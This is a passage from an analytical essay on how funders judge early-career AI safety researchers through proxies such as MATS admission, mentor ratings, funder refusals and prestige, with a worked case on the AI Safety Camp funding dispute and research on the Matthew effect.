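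| Cohort | Chance that a random admitted applicant outscored a random rejected one on the coding test | Correlation between coding score and mentors' ratings | Variation in ratings that all features together explained | Variation that meaningless features would explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 71% | −0.11 | 8% | 5–9% |
| Summer 2025 | 70% | −0.18 | 34% | 11–14% |
| Winter 2026 | 78% | 0.02 | 26% | 13–17% |

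The coding test predicted who got in, but not who did well afterwards. The analyst therefore advised MATS to drop it or give it less weight.

The last column is a calculation that the original lacks. A statistical model that fits several features to a few dozen people will usually appear to explain some of the variation between them, even if the features are random numbers. On average, the share it appears to explain by luck is the number of features divided by one less than the number of people. These models used 57, 67 and 55 fellows, with three to five features in the first cohort and seven to nine in the others, depending on how the features are counted. By this standard, MATS learned nothing from the application about how the first cohort's fellows would perform, and a modest amount about the other two cohorts.

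The analyst concluded that application features explain "at most" about 25% of the variation, but the figure for summer 2025 is 34%. Another sign of haste is a table of survey results that implausibly puts nearly every recent alumnus who replied at both an AI safety organisation and a leading AI company. These figures are the most detailed available on MATS, but they deserve less trust than a signed paper would.

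### Why the correlations are hard to interpret

Mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, so the figures are subject to range restriction. In winter 2023–24, for example, 40% of fellows had a perfect score on the coding test, compared with 15% of applicants, and the test can't rank those fellows against each other.

Selection can also hide a real advantage of good coders, because a poor coder who got in usually had some other strength, like the professors who trained at obscure universities. If everything follows a bell curve, the correlation one would see among fellows is:

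(t − a × r × k) / √((1 − a² × k) × (1 − r² × k))

Here t is the correlation between the test and performance among all applicants, a is the correlation between the test and the overall judgement that decides admission, and r is the correlation between that judgement and performance. The share of the variance in overall judgements that disappears among those admitted is k, which is 0.83 if a tenth of applicants get in.

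The admission figures in the table imply that a was about 0.4 in the first two cohorts. If r was 0.5 and t was 0.2, the test would be mildly useful for choosing among applicants, but its correlation with performance among fellows would be only 0.04. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of −0.09, with a 95% range from about −0.23 to 0.05. The data are good evidence against a strong relationship between coding scores and performance, but don't rule out a weak one. Dropping the test may still be sensible, since it takes applicants hours.

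The same formula makes MATS's selection as a whole look less bad. If a panel with r = 0.5 admits the top 5%, its scores will explain only about 4% of the variation among the people admitted, because the panel has already removed most of the differences it can detect. So a programme whose scores barely predict which of its fellows do best may still have chosen well, although ranking the fellows by those scores is nearly pointless.

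The mentors' ratings are also hard to interpret. In *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounts for 60–69% of the variation in the four scores across four cohorts, which means that pairs of scores correlated at about 0.5 on average. The analyst calls this a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of someone affects every separate rating. A mentor who likes a fellow may mark up both their domain skill and their commitment. But people who are good at research may also learn more about AI safety, and the statistics can't distinguish this from a halo effect. Having a different person score each quality, without seeing the other scores, would remove most of a halo effect but not a real connection between the qualities.

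The mentors' ratings may also be too high, because the mentors had chosen the people they were rating, and a low rating would mean admitting they had chosen badly.

*Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compares 32 fellows in the winter 2026 cohort who had a referee from an AI safety organisation with 54 who didn't. Mentors' ratings averaged 7.65 for the first group and 7.31 for the second. In a smaller sample of 59 fellows with scores from central reviewers, those scores explained 18.3% of the variation in ratings, and adding the type of referee explained no more. The reviewers' scores therefore screened off the referee's affiliation, although a sample this small could easily miss a slight effect.

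### Two student fellowships that checked

Effective altruism student groups also run fellowships, but these are discussion courses for beginners. Two of the groups tested whether their admissions scores were useful.

The group at Yale interviewed between 22 and 40 applicants in each round and admitted about 15. Its organisers had noticed that some people who barely got in later became very active. They compared interview scores with later involvement, which ranged from attending events to running the group, and found no correlation. They withdrew their earlier advice that other groups should be selective.

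A reader objected that height doesn't predict much about pay among professional basketball players either, because short players reach that level only if they are exceptional in other ways. The organisers answered that they had admitted most applicants in some rounds, so range restriction couldn't explain everything. The bigger problem was that the groups were small. For summer 2020, the 95% range for the correlation ran from −0.60 to 0.51, so the interviews could have been useless or very good. The organisers' decision still made sense, because interviews took a lot of time and they had no evidence that it was well spent.

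The group at the London School of Economics had better results. Its total scores explained about 35% of the variation in fellows' overall performance, a correlation of about 0.6. Nearly all of this came from the interview, in which four to six applicants discussed a reading and some problems while an organiser took notes. The written application's score for "prospects", based on things like very high grades and impressive activities outside class, did not predict performance.

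The interview probably worked because, like the course, it consisted of discussion. But facilitators both ran the interviews and later judged the course discussions, so some may have been confirming their own first impressions. The numbers were small here too, and total scores didn't predict involvement with the group, the outcome Yale had measured.

The comparison favours MATS's work tests and trial projects over the CV. It also suggests to the funder that admission to a fellowship is better evidence about her applicant if the selectors watched the applicant do research than if they only read about it.

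### Noisy opinions of new researchers

Chan (2023), in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, argued that people take rejection from jobs and programmes too seriously. It is hard to predict whether someone will do well in a job, and even harder to predict whether they could become a great safety researcher. People who do badly in one role often do well in another that looks almost the same. Chan's own experience fits this. OpenAI twice turned Chan down for an internship without an interview, and reviewers harshly criticised the first draft of Chan's first paper.

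Stories like this show that people can succeed after early rejections, but not how often selectors are wrong, because people who were turned down and then left the field rarely write about it.

Chan also reports figures from a senior researcher who looked back on 60 junior researchers and compared first impressions with later opinions. On a ten-point scale, the average change was close to zero, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37. Of the two people who turned out strongest, one had first seemed somewhat above average and the other below average. Whether 1.37 is large depends on the spread of the ratings. The first and later ratings would correlate at about 0.77 if each had a standard deviation of 2, and at about 0.58 if each had a standard deviation of 1.5. Either correlation would be respectable, but the same person gave both ratings and may have been reluctant to revise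 the first.

A late 2024 comment on Chan's post says that the problem had grown since the post appeared. More newcomers wanted to join the field, and more of the people who could assess them had gone back to their own research, so the field relied more on rules of thumb. Admission to MATS is one of the most convenient of these, and the people who know the field best have the least time to check it.

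### What the alumni figures count

MATS says that 75% of its alumni work in the field. For an earlier round of applications, it put the share at 80% of those who finished before 2025. The drop may mean only that the newer group includes more people still studying or looking for work.

The figure may be normal for this kind of programme, even if it sounds high. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, and estimated that about 80% still worked in AI safety. Clay had no formal definition of such work and warned that the estimate was rough. The data came from people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field may be less likely to mention it. Even so, if the fellowships have similar rates, the rate can't justify MATS's higher prestige.

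The research totals have grown faster than the programme:

| | For the winter 2026 round | For the summer 2026 round | For the winter 2027 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 115+ | 150+ | 215+ |
| Citations | 5,200+ | 7,400+ | 17,000+ |
| h-index | 32 | 37 | 59 |

An h-index of 59 means that 59 of the papers have at least 59 citations each. Old papers keep collecting citations after their authors leave, and AI research has expanded, so the totals would have risen even if each cohort had been slightly worse than the one before. Fellows also work on their mentors' agendas, often with the mentors as co-authors, so some of the citations would have gone to the mentors' papers whoever the fellows were.

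In one MATS survey of its alumni, 78% of respondents also said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme. However, fewer than half of the alumni replied, and "possibly" is easy to agree to. Smaller shares said that MATS brought their publication forward, 10% by more than six months and 14% by one to six months.

### Selection effect and treatment effect

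A fellowship's alumni can do well because it chose people who would have done well anyway (a selection effect) or because it made them better (a treatment effect). The group at the London School of Economics found that it is easy to mistake a selection effect for a treatment effect. Applicants it admitted were 35% more likely to take part in its other activities, but the difference disappeared once the analyst controlled for application scores, because the group had admitted people who were already keen.

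MATS's own surveys suggest that a good part of its record comes from selecting committed people, who would often have found another way into the field. When Rocket and colleagues asked the winter 2023–24 fellows what they would most likely have done without the programme, 24% said alignment research on their own and 13% said alignment research with a mentor. In an earlier survey, 35% of alumni said they would have attended without any stipend.

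A funder who only wants to judge the second applicant may not care whether selection or training explains the record, since the applicant is equally good either way. The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to fund MATS itself, and it also matters to the funder when she considers someone MATS turned down. If the record comes mainly from selection, rejected applicants who were almost as strong as those admitted should be almost as good now, but if training accounts for it, they have missed something valuable.

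The natural test of a programme's effect is to compare people who just got in with people who just missed. In the model of selection with 2,200 applicants, 120 places and a panel with r = 0.5, the people admitted are on average 1.07 standard deviations better than the people rejected. Comparing those two groups would therefore make a useless programme look excellent. The last 60 people admitted are on average only 0.13 standard deviations better than the next 60, so if the careers of these two groups then diverge sharply, admission probably caused most of the difference.

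MATS already has the names it would need to compare its fellows with near misses. It put about 63 people on the waiting list for summer 2026, and its mentors ranked applicants in earlier rounds too. Researchers could look up most careers online without a survey. If 75% of 120 fellows and 60% of 63 near misses from one cohort ended up in the field, the difference would only just be statistically significant, so it would be better to pool several cohorts.

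The result of comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off would apply only to people near it. MATS believes that most of its impact comes from a few exceptional fellows, and the comparison would reveal little about them. Arguably, these fellows need the programme least, because they have the most alternatives. Applicants who narrowly miss admission also have alternatives, including other fellowships, so the study would measure MATS against the next best option.

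A lottery among borderline applicants would give even cleaner evidence. When someone proposed one in a forum discussion, a MATS representative objected that mentors are volunteers who want the strongest people they can get, and that useful results would take 6 to 18 months to arrive. The first is a serious objection to a lottery, but it doesn't apply to looking up what happened to past applicants. The representative also said that the funder Coefficient Giving had made several detailed, unpublished studies of MATS's impact. Outsiders can learn from those only that someone who read them kept funding MATS, which is another endorsement.

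### When employers read the same CV

Even a perfect comparison with near misses would not separate what MATS adds to people's skill from what it adds to their credentials and connections. In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, MATS alumni most often said the programme had helped them by improving their research or technical skill (32 people), closely followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The analyst wrote that alumni credited skill less often than connections and credentials, but no single answer was more common than skill.

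If employers hire people partly because MATS admitted them, the employment rate can't be independent evidence that MATS chose well. Suppose there are 100 jobs, 100 fellows and 100 applicants who narrowly missed admission, and the two groups are equally good at research both before and after the programme. Employers can't tell them apart, so they go by the CV and hire 75 of the fellows and 25 of the others. MATS can then report that 75% of its alumni work in the field. A careful study would correctly find that admission tripled a person's chance of a job. But the fellows would be no better at research, so an employer who took the 75% as a reason to trust the credential would be relying on other employers' trust in it.

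Employers still benefit from the programme's selection. If it sorts through 2,200 applications reasonably well, it saves employers from doing the same, which would be worth paying for even if the fellows learned nothing. But the size of this benefit depends on how accurately the programme selects, which we can't infer from the employment rate.

Outcomes that don't depend on the CV would be more informative. Researchers could collect papers that fellows and narrowly rejected applicants wrote two years later, remove the names, and ask specialists to rate them. Acceptance at conferences with double-blind review would be an easier measure to use. A person's second job is better evidence than their first, and a renewed contract is better evidence than a job offer, because the employer has seen the person work.

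## A worked case: the AI Safety Camp funding dispute

AI Safety Camp is an online, part-time programme in which teams of newcomers spend about three months on a research project. In January 2024 its organisers, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, wrote in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they were running the ninth edition without funds and would not run a tenth unless donors paid for it. The ninth edition had 130 participants working on 26 projects. Donors had offered $7,000 on the crowdfunding site Manifund, but the camp would receive the money only if it raised another $21,000.

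Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, replied that he saw a more than 30% chance that funders had declined for some good reason. He had heard from colleagues that the camp used to be good, but had no particular reason to believe it still was. He asked whether anyone had written the case against it, and offered five points himself:

1. Funders had declined to support the camp.
2. MATS was now more prestigious, so the camp probably didn't attract the best people.
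3. Ellen kept sharing essays that respected researchers and most voters on the forum thought were bad.
4. Only two of the papers that the camp listed were from 2022 or later, and neither had appeared at a top conference.
5. The camp had commissioned its own impact assessment.

### How many funders had said no

Lucius Bushnaq, a former participant who worked at Apollo Research, had just given the camp €5,000. He thought a funder's refusal was weak evidence because he wasn't impressed by the average competence of AI safety funders. Another commenter, who had made a different decision about the camp, also thought refusals were weak evidence, because there were so few funders. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, little money was left outside one large funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

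*Funding case AI Safety Camp*, the organisers' appeal from the previous month, gives a better reason to discount the refusals. The camp was short of money partly because it had frozen $255,000 from FTX in case creditors claimed it back. Open Philanthropy had turned down a brief request to replace that money, but the camp hadn't applied to Open Philanthropy's regular programmes, which didn't suit it. The same person had evaluated the camp for two other funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the refusals largely reflected one person's opinion rather than the whole field's.

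Suppose a fund refuses 90% of weak programmes and, because money is short, 60% of good ones. One refusal multiplies the odds that a programme is weak by only 1.5, and a second refusal based on the same evaluator's advice adds no further evidence.

### The comparison with MATS

Linsefors agreed that MATS had stronger participants on average. But she argued that a programme like MATS is the only kind worth running if only the top people matter and MATS never rejects anyone worth training. She wasn't sure about the first condition and thought the second absurd. Some of the camp's participants had later entered MATS, which she took as proof that the camp supports people MATS doesn't yet recognise.

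She was surely right that MATS misses good people, since any realistic selection panel does. The participants who later entered MATS are weaker evidence for the camp, because they may have improved there or may have been good enough already and applied to MATS later. According to one commenter, MATS asked applicants about previous research experience, so the camp may have helped some of them get in by giving them something to list on their applications.

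Kwa had also worried that a less prestigious programme would waste scarce mentors' time. This didn't follow, because the camp didn't recruit its project leaders from the same small group of mentors. Anyone could apply to lead a project, and the leaders worked on the projects themselves in return for the extra help.

Marius Hobbhahn, who had attended both programmes, said that MATS had done more for him but that the camp was probably about 50 times cheaper. Linsefors put the camp's cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant and guessed that MATS cost around $50,000, which would make the camp 17 to 83 times cheaper. A donor could accept everything Kwa said about the participants and still find the camp a better use of a small donation.

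### Papers, alumni and the commissioned assessment

Bushnaq pointed out that the camp had listed only eight papers since it began in 2018. If papers appeared at a steady rate over the six years to the end of 2023, the chance of two or fewer appearing in the last two years would be 47%. The list is therefore almost no evidence of decline, although output per participant may have fallen as the camp grew.

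Linsefors and Ellen added that the camp mainly trains people, so the papers its alumni write afterwards matter more. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an earlier assessment that the camp hadn't commissioned, supports this. An independent researcher interviewed some participants and mentors and estimated that roughly 35% of the camp's value came from letting people test whether research suited them, 30% from signalling their ability to employers and collaborators, and 15% from the research itself. These are one interviewer's impressions, but they suggest that the camp would normally produce few papers even in a good year. The 30% for signalling also means that the camp was partly producing a credential of its own.

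The assessment that the camp did commission came from Arb Research, a consultancy. Its preliminary result was that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000:

cost per researcher = yearly cost / (participants × share who become researchers)

Arb assumed 100 participants, a yearly cost of $60,000 to $300,000, and that 5% to 10% of participants become researchers. These inputs give a range of $6,000 to $60,000 per researcher, and the organisers quoted the two middle estimates. The calculation also attributes every participant who becomes a researcher to the camp. If half of them would have become researchers anyway, the range for each additional researcher is $12,000 to $120,000. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* suggests that some would have, since participants were already becoming more involved in the field when they applied.

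Kwa objected that counting researchers treats them as equally valuable, when a few produce most of the important work. Linsefors accepted this and said she had asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni about how much the camp had helped them.

Ellen called the worry about independence valid. Arb had given the assessment to someone with no connection to the camp, but another member of its staff had attended early editions. Arb itself has a closer connection. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen lists it among the organisations that grew out of conversations at the camp. The arithmetic may still be right, but an outsider should treat the assessment as friendly.

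Alumni also praised the camp directly. Bushnaq said that he might never have become a safety researcher without it, and that four of the six people on his team at Apollo had attended. These accounts are first-hand, unlike most of Kwa's proxies, but people who got little from the camp are less likely to be in the field and reading the forum. Linsefors mentioned one participant who regretted joining. A commenter, William Kiely, asked whether alumni would pay to keep the camp running. Willingness to donate was a better test than praise because donating costs money, and some alumni did donate.

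### An evaluator who read the projects

Oliver Habryka, who had argued with Lewis about deferring to experts, had evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund. He said in the discussion that he had mostly looked at the proposed projects and the people who would lead them. Almost none of them excited him, and he thought the leaders were much worse than in earlier years. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were so few that he recommended against a grant.

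He still thought well of the fund's earlier grants to the camp. But the new format depended more on the project leaders, so he didn't think the camp's past success was a good guide to its future.

Habryka had examined part of what donors would be paying for, so his evidence is of a different kind from Kwa's. Once donors have his explanation, the fund's refusal gives them no further evidence. The fund's managers took a similar view of its reputation when they closed it in 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explained that the fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, and that a new team shouldn't inherit the reputation attached to its name.

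Linsefors later called this reader's judgement "one opinion by one person" and said that people in AI safety are often unexcited by most of what others in the field do. The camp accepted any project that met a minimum standard, so she expected readers to disagree about which ones were good. Reviewers at NeurIPS disagreed even about finished papers, which give a reader more information than a proposal does.

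Peter Barnett, a former participant, had looked at the projects for the 2024 edition and thought that all the ones Linsefors had accepted were good or fine. Ellen ran a separate group of projects aimed at restricting AI development, and Barnett worried that three of its four could make AI safety researchers look careless. Bushnaq had only glanced at the 2024 projects, but thought they were no worse than those in his own year.

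These opinions don't necessarily contradict Habryka's. He thought he had evaluated the 2023 edition, and he was looking for projects exciting enough to fund, while Barnett was asking whether the projects would be a decent introduction to the field. If the camp's value lies mainly in training, Barnett's standard is closer to the right one. But newcomers can also learn bad habits from a bad project, which is why Chris Leong, who led a project in a later edition and was grateful for it, wanted the camp to filter projects more strictly.

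### Kwa and Ellen on social proof

In the essays Ellen had been sharing, Forrest Landry argued that people could never keep sufficiently advanced AI under control. Kwa was 90% sure the essays were crankery. He cited the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had said that scientists in general would probably think so, and a post that users had downvoted to −46. Kwa said he wasn't attacking Ellen's character, but was worried that someone who couldn't recognise bad research would choose bad projects.

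Linsefors answered that she and Ellen chose projects separately and that she had chosen most of them. Bushnaq said that Ellen had been posting similar material during his edition, and that the edition was excellent anyway. Both replies make the essays less relevant to the camp without defending the essays.

Ellen objected that Kwa's first four points seemed to rely on prestige or social proof, which can be good signs of merit but "are also gameable". He then offered social proof himself, saying that the person whose work was in dispute had received $170,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and had discussed the argument for six hours with the researcher Anders Sandberg. The grant shows that someone thought the work was worth funding, and the discussion shows that Sandberg thought it was worth his time, but neither shows that anyone had checked the argument and found it correct.

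Kwa replied that he had to use either his own judgement or some kind of social proof, and that he was trying not to rely on his judgement because it might be biased. He admitted that this had flaws. The camp's posts covered many subjects, and he had neither the time nor the expertise to judge them all. He had read one in his own area and thought it slightly weaker than a post of his that had taken nine person-weeks. He believed the camp's team had spent 24 person-weeks on theirs, but a member of the team put the figure at 12 to 15. Kwa had apparently misjudged the time spent, which only insiders could see, even though he knew the subject.

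Ellen answered that when insiders spread quick, confident judgements about outsiders' work, they "can create an epistemic echo chamber". He asked what Kwa would do about the remaining 5% if Kwa were 95% sure the argument was unsound. If the argument were right, researchers would be working on a problem with no solution.

This is a good reason for somebody to check the argument, but not for everyone to. If each such argument had a 5% chance of being sound and took a week to check, a reader would need about twenty weeks on average to find a sound one. Kwa could reasonably decline to check it, but if everyone declines because others already have, they create an information cascade. Kwa could also have asked people who had read the essays closely which step they thought failed, and whether Ellen had an answer.

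### What each claim was evidence of

| Claim | What it bears on | Was it independent of the others? |
|---|---|---|
| Funders declined | Programme | No, one person had evaluated the camp for two funds |
| MATS is more prestigious | Participants | Partly, since people in one small field form both reputations |
| Readers disliked the essays Ellen shared | Research from outside the camp | Partly, since voters could see the score |
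| The camp produced few recent papers | Research | Yes, anyone can count them |
| The camp produces researchers cheaply | Programme | No, Arb had ties to the camp and surveyed its alumni |
| Alumni praise the camp | Programme | Partly, since they describe their own experiences but several work together |
| Some participants later entered MATS | Participants | Partly, since they could list the camp on their applications |
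| Habryka disliked most of the projects | Research | Yes, but it also explains the refusals in the first row |
| Barnett thought most of the projects were acceptable | Research | Yes, though he was a former participant |

Kwa gave no direct evidence about the training, which the organisers considered the main purpose of the camp. Nearly all such evidence came from people who had liked the training. The two sides could therefore argue at length without their evidence conflicting much.

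### What happened to the camp

The camp survived, and *AI Safety Camp 10* announced an edition for January to April 2025. *Funding Case* (Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch, 2024) reports that the organisers had raised $65,500 on Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 in preliminary grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which made no main grant. The camp received 405 applications, 65% more than the year before, which shows that it was popular, but nobody had disputed that.

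The same argument began again when the organisers raised money for the eleventh edition. Linsefors was leaving because she was tired of organising. Austin Chen gave $1,000 but said he was mostly deferring to what he had read online, and wondered why other donors weren't keener. Another donor wondered the same thing, but said it would worry him less if others gave about thirty times as much as he had offered, and he had made his offer conditional on that. Some of those others, like Chen, were deferring too. The fundraiser brought in $45,115, and *AI Safety Camp 11* announced an edition for January to April 2026.

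In late January 2026, Ellen's appeal, *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, had raised nothing towards its $20,000 minimum, with 41 days left. It opened with praise from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, "Everyone says they are great", which mainly reports other people's opinions. Manifund's *12th edition of AI Safety Camp* also says that the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match donations. Mowshowitz (2025) mentions in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had advised that fund on its grants three times, including in 2025. A donor therefore can't assume that his praise and the fund's offer were independent. The organisers also promised to examine projects' research assumptions more rigorously, which partly addresses Habryka's and Leong's complaints.

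Later evidence has hardly tested the predictions. Ellen said in 2024 that it would be concerning if later editions led to relatively fewer papers, grants and jobs. His list of grants to projects that began at the camp totals about $1.4 million, roughly three-quarters of it for projects from editions after 2021, which Habryka expected to be worse. But two projects received most of the money. Ellen's own work on the limits of controlling AI received $305,000, and a policy project from the 2023 edition received $594,000 from four funders, including Open Philanthropy.

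If Habryka remembered the year correctly, the policy project came from the edition he had evaluated. It could have been one of the few he liked, so its success doesn't show that he was wrong about the rest. Grants are also just another form of approval from funders, who can see what earlier funders did. Kwa had suggested counting the research that recent participants went on to produce. That would be a better test, especially if someone compared the participants with similar applicants the camp had rejected.

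## The costs of judging by proxies

Several donors to AI Safety Camp decided partly by watching other donors. Deferring like this saves each donor time, but most of the harm falls on other people, including researchers whom nobody has endorsed yet and later funders who mistake earlier grants for independent judgements.

### Why credit goes to the famous

The sociologist Robert Merton named the best-known of these costs in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). He drew on interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that eminent scientists got too much credit and unknown scientists too little for comparable work. This happened mostly when a famous scientist and an unknown one wrote a paper together or made the same discovery separately. A laureate in chemistry said that people who saw his name on a paper tended to remember it and forget the other authors' names. Merton took the name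 from a verse in Matthew's gospel, which says that those who have will receive more and those who have not will lose even what they have.

The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman had conducted the interviews. Merton acknowledged in 1973 that he had used so much of her material that the paper should have carried both their names, but by then it was famous as his. In *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, Rossiter (1993) pointed out that later writers mostly used the first half of the verse, about extra recognition for people at the top. She thought the second half also applied widely, especially to women in science.

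The laureates seem credible because they were describing an injustice that now benefited them. But they could describe only careers that had ended well. One physicist remembered being irritated when a famous man got credit for something the physicist had also worked out, and he suspected that he now got credit for other people's ideas. Merton saw a rough justice in this, but scientists who never become famous lose credit early on and are never compensated for it later.

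Merton also explained how prestige can exaggerate small differences in quality. The French Academy has 40 seats, so it left out Descartes, Rousseau, Flaubert and Proust, among others. He called their position "the 41st chair". Any prize or fellowship with a fixed number of places has a 41st chair, and the person in it may be as good as the people who got in.

### Grants that lead to more grants

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) measures what happened to people on either side of such a line in a Dutch grant programme for recent PhDs. Reviewers scored the applicants, and everyone above a cut-off won a grant of €250,000. Chance largely separated the people just above the cut-off from those just below it. MATS could make the same kind of near-miss comparison.

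| | Just below the cut-off | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Were full professors in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, researchers who had narrowly won the first grant had collected more than twice as much in later grants as those who had narrowly missed it, a difference of about €180,000. Their publications and citations showed no jump at the cut-off, so the first grant doesn't seem to have made them measurably better researchers.

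Part of the gap came from people giving up on applying. The table's figures imply that 44% of the narrow winners who applied for a mid-career grant got one, compared with 25% of the others who applied. If the others had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, 15% of them would have won a grant instead of 10%. The rest of the gap could be because the first grant impressed later reviewers or paid for the time to write a better proposal.

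The effect may be smaller elsewhere. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) analysed 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and Canada. Overall, 26% of applicants who won early funding won again later, compared with 15% of those who were initially rejected. Among applicants near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, with about a 9% chance that the true difference was zero or went the other way. Most of the 11-point gap therefore came from differences between the applicants. Early winners were more likely to apply again, but reviewers don't seem to have given them higher scores. The study tracked each applicant within only one funder, and most of the programmes had no strict cut-off, so it isolates the effect of early funding less well than the Dutch study.

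If discouragement is the main cause, funders can easily address it. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came. The funder in the running example could add a sentence saying this to her rejection letter.

### A famous name on the same work

Grants bring time and equipment as well as prestige. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) isolated the effect of prestige by looking at papers written before a Howard Hughes appointment, and found a small, brief rise in citations. Their 2012 draft is less reassuring about new work. It pairs 3,636 of the winners' papers with papers from the same journals and years that had nearly identical citation records. Papers from two or more years before the appointment gained little or nothing. Papers from the year just before it gained 24 extra citations over the next decade, when the average comparison paper had 68. The gain was about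 twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals.

*On the Causal Effect of Fame on Citations* reports a much larger effect in economics and finance, where papers usually list authors alphabetically. It estimates that a paper by the field's most prolific author and two research assistants would rank 30 percentage points higher in citations if the prolific author's surname came first. Later citations often shorten the other names to "et al.", so readers may never notice a famous second author. The two results are compatible because the winners of the medical appointment were already successful, so the appointment changed their standing much less than hiding a name does.

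A similar experiment happened by accident at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary body that sets technical standards for the internet. It announces each new proposal by email, and when its staff were busy, they sometimes replaced authors' names with "et al." *Status, Quality, and Attention* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2011) compared proposals where this hid a high-status author with proposals where it hid someone else. Names in the announcements explained up to three-quarters of the difference in publication rates between high-status and low-status authors, even though anyone who opened a proposal could see the names on its front page.

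Proposals that the body's working groups had already screened got more scrutiny, and the names made no difference for them. That suggests people use names more to decide what to read than to decide what is good. But the result for ordinary proposals depends on few cases. Simcoe and Waguespack's 2009 draft, *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, counts 127 ordinary proposals with a hidden high-status author. At the average publication rate of 7%, about nine of these would have been published.

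### Whether the extra credit is deserved

Merton thought the Matthew effect was unfair to individuals but might still help science. According to a study he cited, any one chemist reads about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals. A famous name on a paper gets it noticed, so a good finding spreads faster.

The philosopher Michael Strevens went further in *The Role of the Matthew Effect in Science* (2006) and argued that the extra credit is fair. Other people benefit from a discovery only if they trust it enough to use it, and they trust it more readily when it comes from a scientist with a strong reputation. The same result therefore contributes more when that scientist reports it. This argument holds if the scientist earned the reputation by being reliable. If the reputation came from an early grant won by a narrow margin, people are trusting the result because of luck, and the lucky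 scientist gets more credit for being trusted.

Simcoe and Waguespack tested whether readers were right to rely on names. If high-status authors were getting weak proposals through, their published proposals should be less useful than other people's. Patents and academic articles cited both groups' proposals about equally, so the researchers tentatively concluded that names were informative. But the test compares averages. If most high-status authors write excellent proposals, their average will look fine even if their worst proposals were published because of the name.

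Remco Heesen doubts that anyone can tell whether academic stars deserve their standing. In *Academic Superstars: Competent or Lucky?* (2017), he showed that a few people can come to dominate a field simply because researchers prefer to read valuable work, whether those few are unusually able or just lucky. Suppose 1,000 equally good researchers each write ten papers, and each paper has a 5% chance of becoming widely read. About 600 researchers will have no widely read papers, and about a dozen will have three or more and look exceptional.

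Heesen thought that concentrating attention on stars helps if most of them are competent but not if most are lucky, and that it is impossible to know which. The last claim may be too pessimistic. If the stars were merely lucky, their next ten papers would do no better than anyone else's when judged without names. Citations can't settle this, because famous researchers get cited more, but blind review or replication could.

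### What a field misses

When researchers defer to the same few people, they may stop trying other ideas. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. It compared each scientist's subfields with similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield, while other researchers published about 8% more. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

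Few of the stars were editing journals or awarding grants when they died, so they can't have kept many outsiders away directly. The outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't expect to get far by challenging a leader. A kinder explanation is that the star was covering the subject well and others sensibly worked elsewhere. The study can't show whether science as a whole gained from the change, because nobody knows what the stars would have discovered or what the newcomers would otherwise have done.

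A small model illustrates the harm this kind of conformity does. Suppose 20 groups are working on a problem with two possible approaches, only one of which can succeed. Experts are 80% confident that the established approach is the right one, and each group using the right approach has a 10% chance of solving the problem.

| | All 20 groups on the established approach | 17 on the established approach, 3 on the other |
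|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if the experts are right | 88% | 83% |
| Chance of success if they are wrong | 0% | 27% |
| Overall chance of success | 70% | 72% |

Sending three groups to the unpopular approach hardly changes the overall chance of success. Nearly all of the benefit comes when the experts are wrong, so researchers can all follow the experts for years without noticing any loss. Each group would also rather take the approach most likely to work, and a funder who relies on expert endorsements will encourage that choice.

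One newcomer to AI safety described a version of this problem, in which research that is easy to publish and suits AI companies attracts money and jobs. Those attract more people, whose papers make that research more visible. For six months the newcomer thought entering the field meant learning machine-learning engineering and joining a company such as Anthropic. This is one person's impression, but the funder should take the possibility seriously. If most well-known researchers build tools like the first applicant's, few of them will have a reason to endorse the second applicant's attempt to prove that such tools have limits.

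### Gaming the credentials

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose 50% of good researchers and 10% of weak ones would win a fellowship without special preparation, so holding it has a likelihood ratio of 5. Then a new course teaches applicants what selectors like to hear, and it helps a third of those who would have failed, good and weak alike, to win. Now 67% of good researchers and 40% of weak ones have the fellowship, and its likelihood ratio falls to 1.7.

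Lacking the fellowship, however, counts against a researcher just as much as before. Without the course, 50% of good researchers and 90% of weak ones had no fellowship. With it, 33% and 60% have none. The ratio is 0.56 in both cases, so good researchers who can't afford the course gain nothing from the credential's decline.

Institutions also game proxies. Wilhite and Fong (2012), in *Coercive Citation in Academic Publishing*, surveyed researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business. About a fifth said that an editor had pressed them to add citations to the editor's own journal without identifying anything missing from the paper. Such citations raise a journal's impact factor but are not evidence of its quality.

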